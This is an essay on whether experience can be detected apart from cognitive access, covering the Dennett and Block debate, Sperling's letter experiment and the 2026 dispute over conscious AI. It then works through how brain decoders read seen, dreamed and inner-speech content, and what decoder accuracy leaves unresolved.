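Most people believe they see a whole page of words at once when they read. But when a computer follows a reader's gaze and replaces the words she is not looking at with rows of Xs, she does not notice. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, use this experiment to argue that people overestimate how much they consciously see. On Dennett's method, it is a fact about the reader that the page seems full of legible words. The researcher can explain that fact without supposing that she experiences every word. The page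 seems full because whenever she wonders about a word, she looks at it and finds the letters there.

Critics object at step 4 that a researcher who has explained why a woman with a burnt hand believes she is in pain still has to explain the pain. The method would give the same results for a zombie. Dennett accepted this and thought it showed that there was nothing further to explain. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, he warns against thinking that global availability causes consciousness as a further condition, because he holds that the availability is the consciousness. He compares it to fame, which is not an extra property that people acquire once enough others know about them.

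Keith Frankish, who devised the anti-zombies, calls this family of views illusionism. In his 2016 paper *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, he argued that nothing has the private, indescribable feel that experiences seem to have, and that introspection misrepresents brain states as having it. The hard question then becomes how a brain produces the conviction that the feel exists, rather than how it produces the feel. Similarly, psychologists have built a solid object that looks like an impossible triangle from one angle. Understanding it requires asking how an ordinary object can look like that, not what kind of space would allow the triangle to exist.

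The philosopher Galen Strawson called the denial of consciousness the silliest claim anyone has ever made. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if someone seems to herself to be in pain, then surely she is. Dennett answered, in a 2018 exchange quoted in *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?* (2020), that he denied consciousness only "in the sense that Strawson insists upon". He thought the impression of direct acquaintance with special properties of experience was "a philosopher's illusion". Illusionists must therefore explain seeming without feeling, and they say it consists in representing and judging. Many people find that this leaves out what they wanted explained. Love asks what people's reports are evidence of if the feeling they describe doesn't count. An illusionist can reply that they are evidence of the brain states that cause them, including states that make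 a person desperate for water or unable to think about anything but her hand. These states are real, and on this view a doctor who finds all of them has nothing left to find.

### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett argued in 2011 that neuroscientists could never detect an experience that a person had no means of noticing, even with unlimited surgical skill. If neuroscientists could, Dennett's approach would be of little interest to them.

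They imagined surgeons disconnecting the parts of a patient's visual cortex that process colour from the higher brain areas responsible for attention, language and decisions. The colour areas still respond to a red apple as before, but the rest of the brain receives nothing from them. All the other visual areas keep their connections. The patient can say that she sees an apple, that she is looking straight at it, and that it has no colour. If that shade of red used to make her tense, it no longer does, because an emotional reaction would be a way for the colour areas to affect the rest of her.

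Several theories imply that she is still experiencing red. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for instance, thinks experience requires only recurrent processing, in which visual areas pass signals back and forth among themselves, though reporting requires more. Semir Zeki has argued that activity in each specialised visual area produces a small consciousness of its own. The isolated areas have everything these theories require for experiencing colour.

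Cohen and Dennett concluded that such theories are outside science. The patient does everything a person with no colour experience would do, so if her denial doesn't count against the theories, nothing could. They also considered wiring a loudspeaker to the isolated areas. It would produce no speech about colour, because it could not choose a thought and put it into words. Equipment that could do those things might well produce a report of red, but Cohen and Dennett think this would be because the equipment had made the information available, not because it had uncovered an experience that was already there.

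On their view, consciousness does not require behaviour. A completely paralysed patient who can attend to what she hears and hold it in memory would count as conscious, since she could act on the information if her muscles worked.

Cohen and Dennett's argument is strong against anyone who says that the patient certainly sees red, but it gives less support to the claim that she certainly doesn't. Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem implies that the data fit the theory that she experiences colour exactly as well as the theory that she doesn't. Cohen and Dennett can still appeal to simplicity, since their opponents posit an experience that explains nothing anybody observes.

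Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, finds a different gap in Cohen and Dennett's argument, which at best rules out experience that has no function at all. It doesn't rule out experience without cognitive access. A person has cognitive access to content when she can use it directly to report, reason or act. An experience that only made her tense would have a function but lack cognitive access, and so would one that she could report only after a further step, such as shifting her attention. Many of the scientists whom Cohen and Dennett criticise need to claim only that experience can occur without cognitive access.

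### Twelve letters

The philosopher Ned Block (1995) drew the distinction behind this debate, between phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, and access consciousness, which is a state's availability for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) contrasts functionalists, who identify consciousness with a causal role, with physicalists like himself, who identify it with whatever biological process fills that role. An artificial pump can do a heart's job without being a heart, and Block thinks something could likewise do the job of consciousness without being conscious.

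His main evidence that experience and access can occur separately begins with an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. Volunteers who tried to name all twelve managed four or five, though they often said they had seen more. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to name. Volunteers could now name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know beforehand which row they would be asked to name, they must have retained about three letters from every row, or nine in all. This advantage largely disappeared if the tone came a second late.

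Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, argues that people are conscious of more than they can report or think about. In outline:

1. Volunteers say that they see all or almost all of the letters.
2. The tone shows that their brains briefly hold the specific shapes of most of them.
3. Working memory, the small store that people use for reporting and reasoning, holds only about four items.
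4. The simplest explanation is that the volunteers are right and experience the specific shapes of most of the letters, including many that never reach working memory.

This also supplies a reply to Cohen and Dennett. Block's argument does not need experiences that can never be accessed, and according to *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over*, a contribution to the debate that followed, he said so repeatedly. A volunteer in Sperling's experiment can name the letters in any one row but not in all of them, and her experience of the letters in the other rows is accessible but not accessed. In the perfect experiment, by contrast, the rest of the patient's brain can't access the colour areas. Someone who accepts Block's reading of Sperling can leave the patient's case open, or can argue that if a process in the visual areas turns out to be the experience of colour in ordinary people, it probably remains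 so after the surgery.

*Cognitive Access* (2011) challenges Block on a related concession. He grants that experience does not overflow all access, because there has to be something it is like for the person who has it, which suggests that she is aware of it in some way. He has proposed that this awareness need not be cognitive. The paper argues that no existing account of non-cognitive access explains what it needs to explain.

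### The rival reading

Critics accept the first three steps and reject the last. Cohen and Dennett hold that the volunteers' brains store the letters unconsciously, and that the letters in a row become conscious only when the tone directs attention to that row. On their view, the volunteers experience a few particular letters before the tone and have the impression that there are others, which would explain why they say they see them all. Phillips argues in *Perception and Iconic Memory* that the tone may help determine the experience itself, since later events can affect how people perceive slightly earlier ones.

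Block objects that his critics have to invent a "generic" experience, of letters but of no letters in particular, for which there is "no independent rationale". People do have something like it at the edge of vision, where they can tell that there is print but can't read it, though it sounds odd when the letters are bright and well spaced. Cohen and Dennett add that when researchers include shapes that only resemble letters in the array, volunteers still say they saw only letters. The volunteers' reports, which Block needs at step 1, are therefore not very accurate about details.

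Newer experiments have clarified the disagreement without settling it. In a study that Phillips reviews, Annelinde Vandenbroucke, Lamme and colleagues showed volunteers a set of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second, followed by a blank interval and then a second set. A cue marked the location of one rectangle, and the volunteers said whether its tilt had changed. They performed as if they had stored about ten rectangles when the cue came a second after the first set vanished, but just under six when it came after the second set had appeared. Their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both conditions, and the researchers took this to show that the extra four items were conscious.

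Phillips points out that the volunteers rated their confidence only about the cued rectangle. They would have judged any one rectangle well if cued, but that doesn't mean they had the same insight into all ten at once, just as it doesn't mean they could have detected changes in all ten without a cue. He also describes how an unconscious trace could explain their performance. A rectangle that volunteers had processed without experiencing it might look familiar the second time, and one with a new tilt might look slightly wrong.

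Phillips applies the same scepticism to experiments that seem to favour his own side. Zohar Bronfman and colleagues found that volunteers could judge whether the letters in rows they were not asked about had varied or similar colours, and argued that the volunteers must have experienced the individual colours. Emily Ward and colleagues gave volunteers a finer scale for describing what they saw, and most chose a general sense of colour without the colours of particular letters. Ward's group also shuffled the colours among the letters on half the trials. Volunteers did not notice at all, although they judged the variety as well as before. Phillips doubts that this shows they never experienced the individual colours. He notes that both sides already agree that those colours did not reach working memory, which alone would stop people from reporting or comparing them, whether or not they had experienced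 them.

Phillips generalises this by arguing that one can accept whatever an experiment shows about the information in someone's brain, yet dispute the assumption used to draw conclusions about experience from it. He traces the difficulty to the way scientists first identify conscious states, by report and deliberate action. These are equally signs of cognitive access, so the starting cases have both consciousness and access or neither. He doubts that treating consciousness as a natural kind, as Bayne and colleagues recommend, will overcome this. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether experience requires access, but six years later Phillips found no consensus.

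### Doing and being

The same disagreement arose over computers in 2026. Anil Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised integrated information theory, argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and recommended that researchers treat this as the default position. They argued this partly because they distinguish sharply between intelligence and consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth describes this as the difference between doing and being. A system shows intelligence by achieving goals, whereas consciousness is what it is like to be the system. The two go together in people, but Seth thinks that is no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

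The neuroscientist Steve Fleming objected that this distinction counts too much as intelligence. His *Unconscious by default?* (2026) argues that the *Nature* article treats anything that amounts to "doing, or performing functions" as intelligence. But researchers have learned what they know about human consciousness by studying functions, such as global availability, people's knowledge of their own mental states, and their sense of controlling what they do. If all of these are intelligence, then a machine's abilities would only be further evidence that it was intelligent, however closely they resembled human consciousness. Fleming concludes that argument rather than experiment has ruled out conscious AI.

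That overstates the case a little, since Seth, Block and Tononi also gave reasons for thinking conscious AI unlikely that do not depend on the distinction. They questioned whether computation is enough for consciousness and appealed to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Seth's own essay mentions evidence that some neurons fire to clear away metabolic waste, which a silicon replacement would not need to do. But Fleming is right that on their definition no test of what a machine does could count as evidence that it was conscious. Bayne and colleagues, who plan to extend tests from healthy adults to less familiar beings, would then lose most of those tests.

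Fleming adds that he and the philosopher Nick Shea find it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness might depend on biology. Planning and imagination might too, and experiments will have to show which do. Seth himself writes that it is difficult, and probably impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. If so, defining intelligence as doing and consciousness as being may describe brains badly, even if the definitions work.

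Fleming, in *The Elusive Self*, expects the idea of a consciousness separated from behaviour and function to be abandoned, as *élan vital* was, the vital spark that some people once thought distinguished living things from dead matter. Once biologists had explained reproduction, growth and metabolism, there was no spark left to explain. But the comparison assumes what is in dispute. The only grounds for believing in the spark were the things it was supposed to explain, whereas people take themselves to be aware of their own pain whether or not it explains anything.

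### What each side would have to give up

Block has to give up the idea that a person's sincere and attentive denial settles whether she has an experience. This is awkward for him because he relies on volunteers who say that they saw all the letters. He can defend trusting Sperling's volunteers more than the patient with the isolated colour areas, since their brains are intact, while her denial comes from a brain that receives nothing from those areas. But he then needs a way to decide when to trust reports without relying on reports. Seth, Block and Tononi face a similar problem when they set functions aside. Their claims about which biology matters have to come from studying people, and they identify people as conscious by what those people say and do.

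Cohen and Dennett must reject some of the same volunteers' testimony, since they hold that people are often wrong about how much they see. More seriously, they must deny that there is always a further fact about what someone felt. Suppose that a sedated patient's brain processes a wound for a few seconds, in enough detail to make her heart race, but not in a form that she could attend to or remember. Most people would want to know whether it hurt. On a strictly functional view, once her doctors know which functions were working, there is nothing more to find out. If those functions fall between the clear cases, the doctors can only decide whether to call it pain.

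Fleming accepts a version of this consequence. He predicts that sorting people, animals and machines into conscious and not conscious will not settle how to treat them. In his view, a being's moral claim on others may come from its biology, its frailty and its need to keep itself alive, and a machine might have every function that people associate with consciousness and still lack that claim. Kate's thirst would then matter because she was a living body short of water, whereas most of those who wondered about her scan thought her thirst mattered because of how it felt.

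## How brain decoders read content and what they presuppose

People who think that outside measurement can detect experience often point to brain decoders. A decoder is a statistical model that infers from recorded brain activity what a person is seeing, hearing, remembering or silently saying. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, describes one of the newest. While a scanner recorded the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the skull, healthy volunteers typed sentences they had memorised. The decoder reconstructed the sentences with an average of 29 errors per 100 characters.

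This result is about content. Knowing how researchers build a decoder helps us judge whether it can also show that experience is present. The basic procedure is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A decoder with two recording sites

Suppose a researcher wants to tell from a brain scan whether a volunteer is looking at lines that tilt left or right. She shows him three pictures of each kind and records the activity at two sites in his visual cortex, A and B. The readings are invented for illustration and are in arbitrary units.

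| Trial | Tilt | Site A | Site B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | left | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | left | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | right | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 5 | right | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | right | 7 | 8 | −1 |

She has now recorded the activity and labeled each trial "left" or "right". The labels come from her choice of pictures, not from the brain.

Next she fits weights. Neither site is much use alone. Site A responds a little more to left tilts, but its readings also rise and fall for some other reason, perhaps because the volunteer is more alert on some trials. No cut-off on site A sorts more than four of the six trials correctly, and the same is true of site B. So she uses a weighted sum, like the one in the pain signature, with a constant added:

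score = w₁A + w₂B + w₀

A computer looks for weights that make the score positive on every left trial and negative on every right trial, with the widest possible gap between the two groups. Here it finds w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and w₀ = 0, so the score is A − B. Subtracting B from A cancels anything that raises both equally, and the sign of the score correctly sorts all six trials.

Sorting those six trials proves little, because with enough sites a computer can find weights that fit any labels, even random ones. So she has to test the decoder on trials she did not use for fitting. Suppose she runs three more left trials, with readings of (9, 7), (7, 4) and (5, 6), and one more right trial, with readings of (2, 4). The scores are 2, 3, −1 and −2. The decoder gets the third left trial wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy is 75 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone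 tossing a coin would get at least three out of four right 31 percent of the time, so she needs many more trials before she can claim the decoder works.

### Tilted lines, dreams and stories

Kamitani and Tong, in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, built a decoder of this kind in 2005, using 400 sites and eight tilts. Cells in the visual cortex that prefer the same tilt cluster in columns, which in monkeys are less than half a millimetre wide. The scanner measured cubes 3 mm across, and each cube should contain cells that prefer every tilt. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* recounts that researchers had therefore assumed fMRI was too coarse to pick up the differences. But some cubes responded very slightly more to one tilt than to others, and a weighted sum could combine these preferences across cubes. Kamitani and Tong fitted one weighted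 sum for each tilt, and the decoder's answer was the tilt with the largest sum. Its typical error for the four volunteers ranged from 18 to 31 degrees, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. For two of them, a decoder fitted on one day worked almost as well more than a month later.

They deliberately used only weighted sums. A more flexible model could have computed the tilt itself from activity that only mapped light and dark on the screen, so its success would not have shown what information the visual cortex had about tilt.

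Kamitani and Tong then laid two sets of stripes over each other at right angles and told the volunteers which set to watch. The picture was the same either way, but a decoder trained on single sets identified the watched set on nearly 80 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. The decoder must therefore have picked up something about the volunteer's state of mind. Even here, the researchers labeled each trial according to their own instructions. To make sure the volunteers followed these instructions, the researchers had them report small changes in the width of the stripes.

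Kamitani's laboratory moved on to dreams. In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) scanned three people as they fell asleep, woke them when their brain waves showed a pattern typical of early sleep, and asked what they had been seeing, until each person had given at least 200 visual reports. From the reports they drew up about 20 categories for each dreamer, such as cars and men, and scanned the same people while they were awake and looking at photographs from each category. Decoders trained only on the waking scans used the activity just before each awakening to predict what the dreamers went on to report. Kamitani told Costandi, in *Scientists Read Dreams*, that nine seconds of activity were enough to predict with 75 to 80 percent accuracy whether there was a man in the dream.

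In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues decoded running text from fMRI scans of people listening to a story or silently imagining telling one, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). Their system works in the opposite direction from the toy decoder, using a model fitted to one person's scans to predict that person's brain response to any given words. To decode a new scan, a language model proposes possible continuations of the text, the fitted model predicts the brain's response to each, and the system keeps those whose predicted responses best match the recording. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the training took dozens of hours of scanning with members of the laboratory.

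Kamitani and Tong's worry about flexible models is more serious for decoders that use a language model, because the language model will write fluent English whatever the brain is doing. Fluent output is therefore no evidence that the decoder works, and researchers have to show that the decoded text's meaning matches the story better than chance.

### Captions for films, watched and remembered

Tomoyasu Horikawa, who led the dream study, later developed a two-stage method for decoding whole scenes instead of single categories. For *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), he scanned six native Japanese speakers while they watched short videos, and used 20 captions per video, written by other people.

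1. A language model converts each caption into a long list of numbers, called semantic features, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Horikawa fits weights that predict each of these numbers from brain activity, much as the toy decoder predicts tilt.
2. A new scan then yields a list of predicted features, which somebody still has to put into words. The computer starts from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggests words to insert or replace, and the computer keeps the versions whose features come closest to those predicted from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a readable sentence.

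To score the sentences, Horikawa compared each one with the captions of 100 videos, only one of which the volunteer had watched. The sentence matched the right video about half the time in all six volunteers, compared with 1 percent by chance. He then gave the volunteers a verbal cue and asked them to picture a video from memory. Although the decoder had been trained only on watched videos, it picked out the remembered one nearly 40 percent of the time in the volunteers for whom it worked best, but accuracy varied a good deal between people. For both tests, Horikawa averaged five scans of each video to reduce noise, though sentences from single scans of remembered videos also scored reasonably well.

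Removing the brain's language areas from the analysis made little difference, so the decoded sentences do not come from the volunteers describing the scenes to themselves. The decoder's output was in English, which was not the volunteers' first language.

Horikawa also checked how much the language models contributed. When he scrambled the word order of a sentence, its features matched the brain data less well, which suggests that the brain data contained information about who was doing what to whom. When he fitted the weights on captions with scrambled words, the generated sentences were scrambled too. These are good controls, but they do not rule out a bias towards ordinary scenes. All the videos came from the web, and Horikawa concedes that nobody knows whether the method could describe unusual events, such as a man biting a dog.

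The captions limited the decoder's output. Horikawa had asked the annotators to describe what was visible, not how it made them feel, so the decoded sentences rarely mention emotions. A volunteer who is terrified of snakes and one who keeps them as pets would probably get much the same caption for a film of a snake. In *Mind Captioning*, a page of questions and answers about the work, Horikawa says the text reflects subjective experience to some extent, because it tends to resemble the captions that each volunteer rated as closest to what they saw, but that this needs further validation. In the paper, he calls the method an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content, and suggests training future decoders on people's own reports.

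### Words that nobody speaks

Decoding speech works best with implanted electrodes. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people whose paralysis had left them with unintelligible speech or none. All four already had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Because trying to speak aloud tires these patients, the researchers wanted to know whether these electrodes could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves.

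Kunz and colleagues began with seven short words, so guessing would be right one time in seven. In one participant, the decoder identified silently spoken words 73 percent of the time and words the participant tried to say aloud 98 percent of the time. The pattern of brain activity for a word was similar in both cases but weaker when the word was silent. The researchers then had participants silently say whole sentences shown on a screen, and decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14 and 33 percent of words wrong for three participants. With 125,000 words, it got between 26 and 54 percent wrong for two.

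In these trials, the researchers knew which words the participants should have been saying. They also tried to decode inner speech that nobody had asked for. Two participants counted the shapes of one colour in a grid of mixed shapes, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise during the trial. Kunz and colleagues had restricted the language model to numbers and made it choose each one independently, so it had no tendency to count upwards and the rise must have come from the brain.

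Freer thought was much harder to decode. The researchers asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation, for example, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words for the verbal thoughts than for the cleared minds, but most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases matched what participants had thought.

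Non-invasive decoders face the same difficulty. Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, argues that nobody can collect recordings that pair brain activity with a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Researchers can tell volunteers what to say to themselves, but cannot check that the volunteers do it. Asking them afterwards does not show when each word occurred. Jain therefore studied silent reading, where the researcher knows which word is on the screen. One person read about 240,000 words over 49 hours, one word at a time, wearing 19 scalp electrodes. The decoder ranked possible words by how well they fitted each recording, and put the right one in its top ten more often than chance. It improved steadily with more data and showed no sign of levelling off.

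Larger studies also rely on words that the researchers supply. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, pooled data from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words in three languages, and could decode words that did not appear in the training data. Decoding worked better for reading than for listening, and better with magnetic recordings than with EEG. The volunteers in Dolan's report supplied their own labels by typing, so the decoder may have relied partly on the brain's commands to their fingers.

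### Borrowing another person's labels

A decoder fitted to one person usually fails on another, because brains differ in detail. Kamitani and Tong found that the map of preferred tilts differed from one volunteer to the next. Each person therefore used to need many hours in a scanner to have a decoder fitted to them.

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, found a way to avoid most of this work. They scanned three people and treated each in turn as the newcomer. They built decoders from ten hours of scans of the other two listening to stories. All three also watched the same 70 minutes of silent films. By comparing responses to the films, the researchers fitted a converter that turned the newcomer's brain activity into the activity expected in the other two brains. They then scanned the newcomer listening to a story, converted that activity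 and ran the decoders on it.

The match between decoded and actual text was 8.3 standard deviations above chance. A decoder trained on ten hours of the newcomer's own data scored 15.3, so the borrowed one did a little more than half as well, although the newcomer had supplied no verbal training data. *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reports that the approach cut training from 16 hours to one. It could help people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage and may not be able to follow the stories. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* uses silent films in the same way to map how the brain represents meaning, and suggests that this could extend to children.

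It is less clear whether researchers can decode without any data from the new person. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) describes decoding pictures from the brain activity of people the model was not trained on as a largely unsolved problem, and attributes this to the available data. Some datasets cover a few people who saw thousands of pictures, while others cover many people who saw very few. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a decoder that adapts to new people and new scanners without refitting. This saves computation and scanning time, but the decoder still needs some examples of the new person's brain responses, matched to the pictures they saw.

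### What accuracy leaves open

The labels for these decoders come from the picture on the screen, the instructions, a stranger's caption, the keys that someone pressed or what a dreamer said on waking. None of these is a measurement of experience. Researchers treat them as labels for what people see or think because the volunteers are awake and cooperative, or have just woken up and said what they saw. This bridging principle is very safe for healthy adults, but a decoder's accuracy is no evidence for it.

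The toy decoder shows why. Suppose the researcher renames the second column of her table from "tilt" to "tilt that he experienced". The readings stay the same, the computer finds the same weights, and the decoder gets the same three of four new trials right. Even ten years of perfect results would support "he experienced a left tilt" and "a left tilt was on the screen and his visual cortex responded to it" equally well. Researchers can often decode pictures that volunteers deny seeing, so in practice the second description can be true without the first (see the section on when decoded content and reported experience differ).

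Decoders also have no output that means "nobody is experiencing this", unless researchers train them to produce one. Suppose the researcher takes her volunteer out of the scanner and puts in a bottle of water. Electrical noise gives readings of 1.2 at site A and 0.9 at site B, so the score is 0.3 and the decoder outputs "left". Kamitani and Tong's decoder would likewise output one of its eight tilts for the bottle, and the captioning method would produce some string of words.

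*SI-SD* (2023) is one example. Its decoder sorted EEG from sleeping people into 15 categories of meaning. On people it had not been trained on, it was right 24 percent of the time in the middle and deep stages of non-REM sleep and 21 percent of the time in REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. People woken from deep sleep often say that nothing was going through their minds, but the decoder still assigns their brain activity to one of the 15 categories. Its success shows that sleeping brains carry information about meaning, but not which of the sleepers were having experiences.

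It is hard to add the missing output, one that would indicate that a person is not conscious. The researcher could include trials with a blank screen, but a person looking at a blank screen is still conscious. She could have the decoder answer "neither" whenever the score is close to zero, but a volunteer daydreaming about lunch might also get that answer. The decoder that Kunz and colleagues built can stay silent, but its silence shows only that the participant is not saying words inwardly.

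A decoder that could answer "no experience" would need training trials with that label, which again raises Browning and Veit's problem of identifying unconscious cases. Researchers could label trials by what people say on waking, but some who report no dream have probably had one and forgotten it. A flawless detector of experience would disagree with the labels on those trials, and researchers would count its correct answers as errors. A detector that tracked what people remember would be less accurate but would get a perfect score.

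Horikawa writes that mind captioning could be applied to infants and animals. It might well caption what a baby is watching, and that would be a remarkable finding about how the baby's brain organises scenes. The caption alone would not show that the baby experienced the scene, though most people already have another reason to think it did.

### Du Bois-Reymond's sleeper, with a scanner

The dream study is the closest anyone has come to testing du Bois-Reymond's example of the sleeper, whose brain becomes incomprehensible to a perfectly informed observer when the first dream image appears. That observer would know about every atom in the brain, while Horikawa and colleagues had only readings from cubes of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. But they could often tell whether there was a man in the dream, which the observer could not do because he had nothing to connect the motion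 of the atoms with men, cars or anything else.

They could do this because they woke the sleepers and asked what they had seen. They also relied on the discovery that dreaming of a man and looking at a photograph of one produce similar activity in the higher visual areas. The decoders were trained only on photographs, so they could not have picked up this similarity from the dream reports. The similarity supports Lange's comparison of the observer to a telegraph clerk who learns to read the clicks, although these observers had to learn the code from the people sending the messages.

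The researchers depended on the dreamers' reports in at least three ways. They used the reports to decide which scans counted as scans of a dream. Costandi writes that the team woke people about ten times an hour and got a visual dream six or seven times, so the main analysis left out the other three or four awakenings. The reports also limited which categories the decoder could identify. *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, a later analysis of the same recordings, explains that a category had to appear in at least ten of a person's reports, which left 26 categories for one dreamer and 16 for another. Finally, the researchers used the reports to judge whether each prediction was correct.

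The last of these matters most, because dream reports are poor records. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* calls them distorted or fragmentary, since people form new memories badly while asleep. Suppose a woman dreams of a man and a car but remembers only the car on waking. A decoder that detects both will be scored as wrong about the man. Some of the 20 to 25 percent of wrong answers about men could therefore be the dreamers' mistakes rather than the decoder's. Asking dreamers questions while they are still asleep, as that study did, shortens the time between dream and report but still relies on what the dreamer reports.

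In 1966 the dream researchers Calvin Hall and Robert Van de Castle hoped that instruments would one day show dreams as if on television, so that nobody would need to ask the dreamer. *Reporting dream experience* compares this with the "dream-catcher test" proposed by the philosopher Antti Revonsuo. One team would build a three-dimensional model of a dream using only brain activity, and another would build one using only the dreamer's report. The dream-catcher would pass if the models matched. Passing would be impressive, but the test would still use the report as the standard. Kamitani's laboratory suggests on its website that its method may work beyond experiences that people can report. That may be true, but researchers would have no way to check the decoder's answer for a dream that nobody could report.

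### Brain privacy and mental privacy

The philosopher Amihud Gilead concluded from this dependence on reports that decoders do not read minds at all. *Can Brain Imaging Breach Our Mental Privacy?* (Gilead 2014) distinguishes the privacy of the brain from the privacy of the mind. Anyone with the right equipment can inspect a person's brain, so a scan can breach its privacy, but only that person has access to their mind. Gilead accepts that mind and brain are inseparable but denies that they are identical, so he holds that a scan gives access to the brain but not to the mind.

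In Gilead's main example, an examiner silently watches a scan of his brain and thinks, "He is thinking about a white rose." The examiner can check this only by asking him. Even if the same signal has appeared hundreds of times when he was thinking about a white rose, Gilead says he might be thinking about something else this time. He argues that each mind is unique and brains change, so no law connects a type of brain signal with a type of thought. Researchers would have to interpret the signal afresh each time, with his help. He concludes that we have "nothing to worry about" regarding mental privacy.

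Gilead is right that the meaning of the signals comes from the subjects, and he describes the problem with spontaneous thought exactly. Kunz and colleagues were in the position of his examiner when their decoder produced gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and they did not report the phrases, for the reason he gives.

Researchers need reports to build a decoder, but they don't need a new report each time they use it. Thermometers were first calibrated against touch, yet we can read one without putting a hand in the water. If researchers had to interpret brain signals afresh each time, Kamitani and Tong's decoder would have been useless a month later, and Horikawa's sentences would have picked out the right video only by chance, once in a hundred attempts. Tang and Huth's converters even carried a decoder from one person's brain to another's. These regularities are too loose to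 be laws, and any single answer may be wrong, as in Gilead's example. But if a method is usually right about what someone is watching or hearing, its users can learn something about that person's mind from it.

Gilead's best answer is that this information does not amount to access. He considers the objection that if mind and brain are inseparable, inspecting one should reveal the other, and replies that only the physical side can be inspected. But someone who sees one face of a coin can know what is on the other without turning it over, if she knows which coins are in circulation. Inseparability is what this kind of inference requires. Gilead's standard for access is so high that even his wife does not meet it. He says she knows his wishes and beliefs well, but only through their effects on the life they share, never as they are in his mind.

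*Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* notes that "mind reading" has two familiar senses. In science fiction, someone simply views another person's thoughts. In psychology, it means working out what others want or believe, as people do all day. Gilead argues against the first, and decoders do the second by unusual means. *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy* argues that because people usually find ordinary mind reading morally unobjectionable, it is hard to say what would violate a right to mental privacy. This is a real puzzle about rights, but in raising it the paper accepts that a scanner can do what an observant friend does.

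Gilead seems to leave room for this. He says early on that intentional states, the ones that are about something, have a content that should not count as subjective. If so, how it is for him to think of the white rose is private, but the rose is not, and no decoder in this section measures the private part. On his argument, then, the character of a thought is private but its content is not, and content is what people usually want to keep to themselves. A man secretly planning to leave his job, for example, cares more about hiding the plan from his employer than about hiding what the planning feels like.

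He later restated the argument in *Brain Imaging and the Human Mind* (2020), basing it on his own metaphysical principle that each mind is a "singular individual pure possibility", wholly different from any other. Readers who do not share this principle have little reason to accept the conclusion, and people who build decoders have acted as though the conclusion were false. Kunz and colleagues, for example, showed that a decoder for attempted speech can learn to ignore inner speech. They also built a lock for inner-speech decoders that the user opens by silently saying a keyword.

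Decoders like Tang and Huth's still need the person's cooperation, but the researchers warn that people may no longer be able to tell what they are cooperating with. If someone agrees to watch silent films in a scanner for an hour, that provides enough data for a decoder to turn her brain responses to a story in a later scan into words.

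## When decoded content and reported experience come apart

Researchers mostly test decoders on things that volunteers can plainly see or hear, so the decoder's output and the volunteer's report usually agree. To find out whether decoding detects experience, they need cases in which the two disagree. Haynes and Rees described one in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli* (2005).

### Tilted lines that nobody saw

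Haynes and Rees also decoded tilt from weighted sums of fMRI readings. They first scanned four people looking at clearly visible stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The readings came from the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They could identify the tilt from a single two-second scan about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

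In a second experiment, four people, including two from the first, looked at a ring of tilted dashes shown in 17-millisecond flashes. A mask, a pattern of lines running in both directions, appeared for 167 milliseconds before and after each flash. The cycle repeated about 75 times in 15 seconds, always with the same tilt. Each volunteer then pressed a button to say which way they thought the dashes had tilted.

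The volunteers were right 50.3 percent of the time, so they were guessing. This was a strict test of invisibility because Haynes and Rees had explained the masking to them beforehand, and a glimpse of the tilt at any point in the 15 seconds would have been enough to answer correctly. The volunteers also had to choose left or right, so the result did not depend on how sure each of them needed to be before reporting that she had seen something.

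Haynes and Rees trained a decoder on some of the masked trials and tested it on the rest. It identified the hidden tilt from a single scan about 57 percent of the time, and performed better than chance for each of the four volunteers. The activity in V1 therefore carried information about the tilt that the volunteers could not use, even to guess. Haynes and Rees concluded that tilt-specific activity in V1 is not enough for someone to see the tilt.

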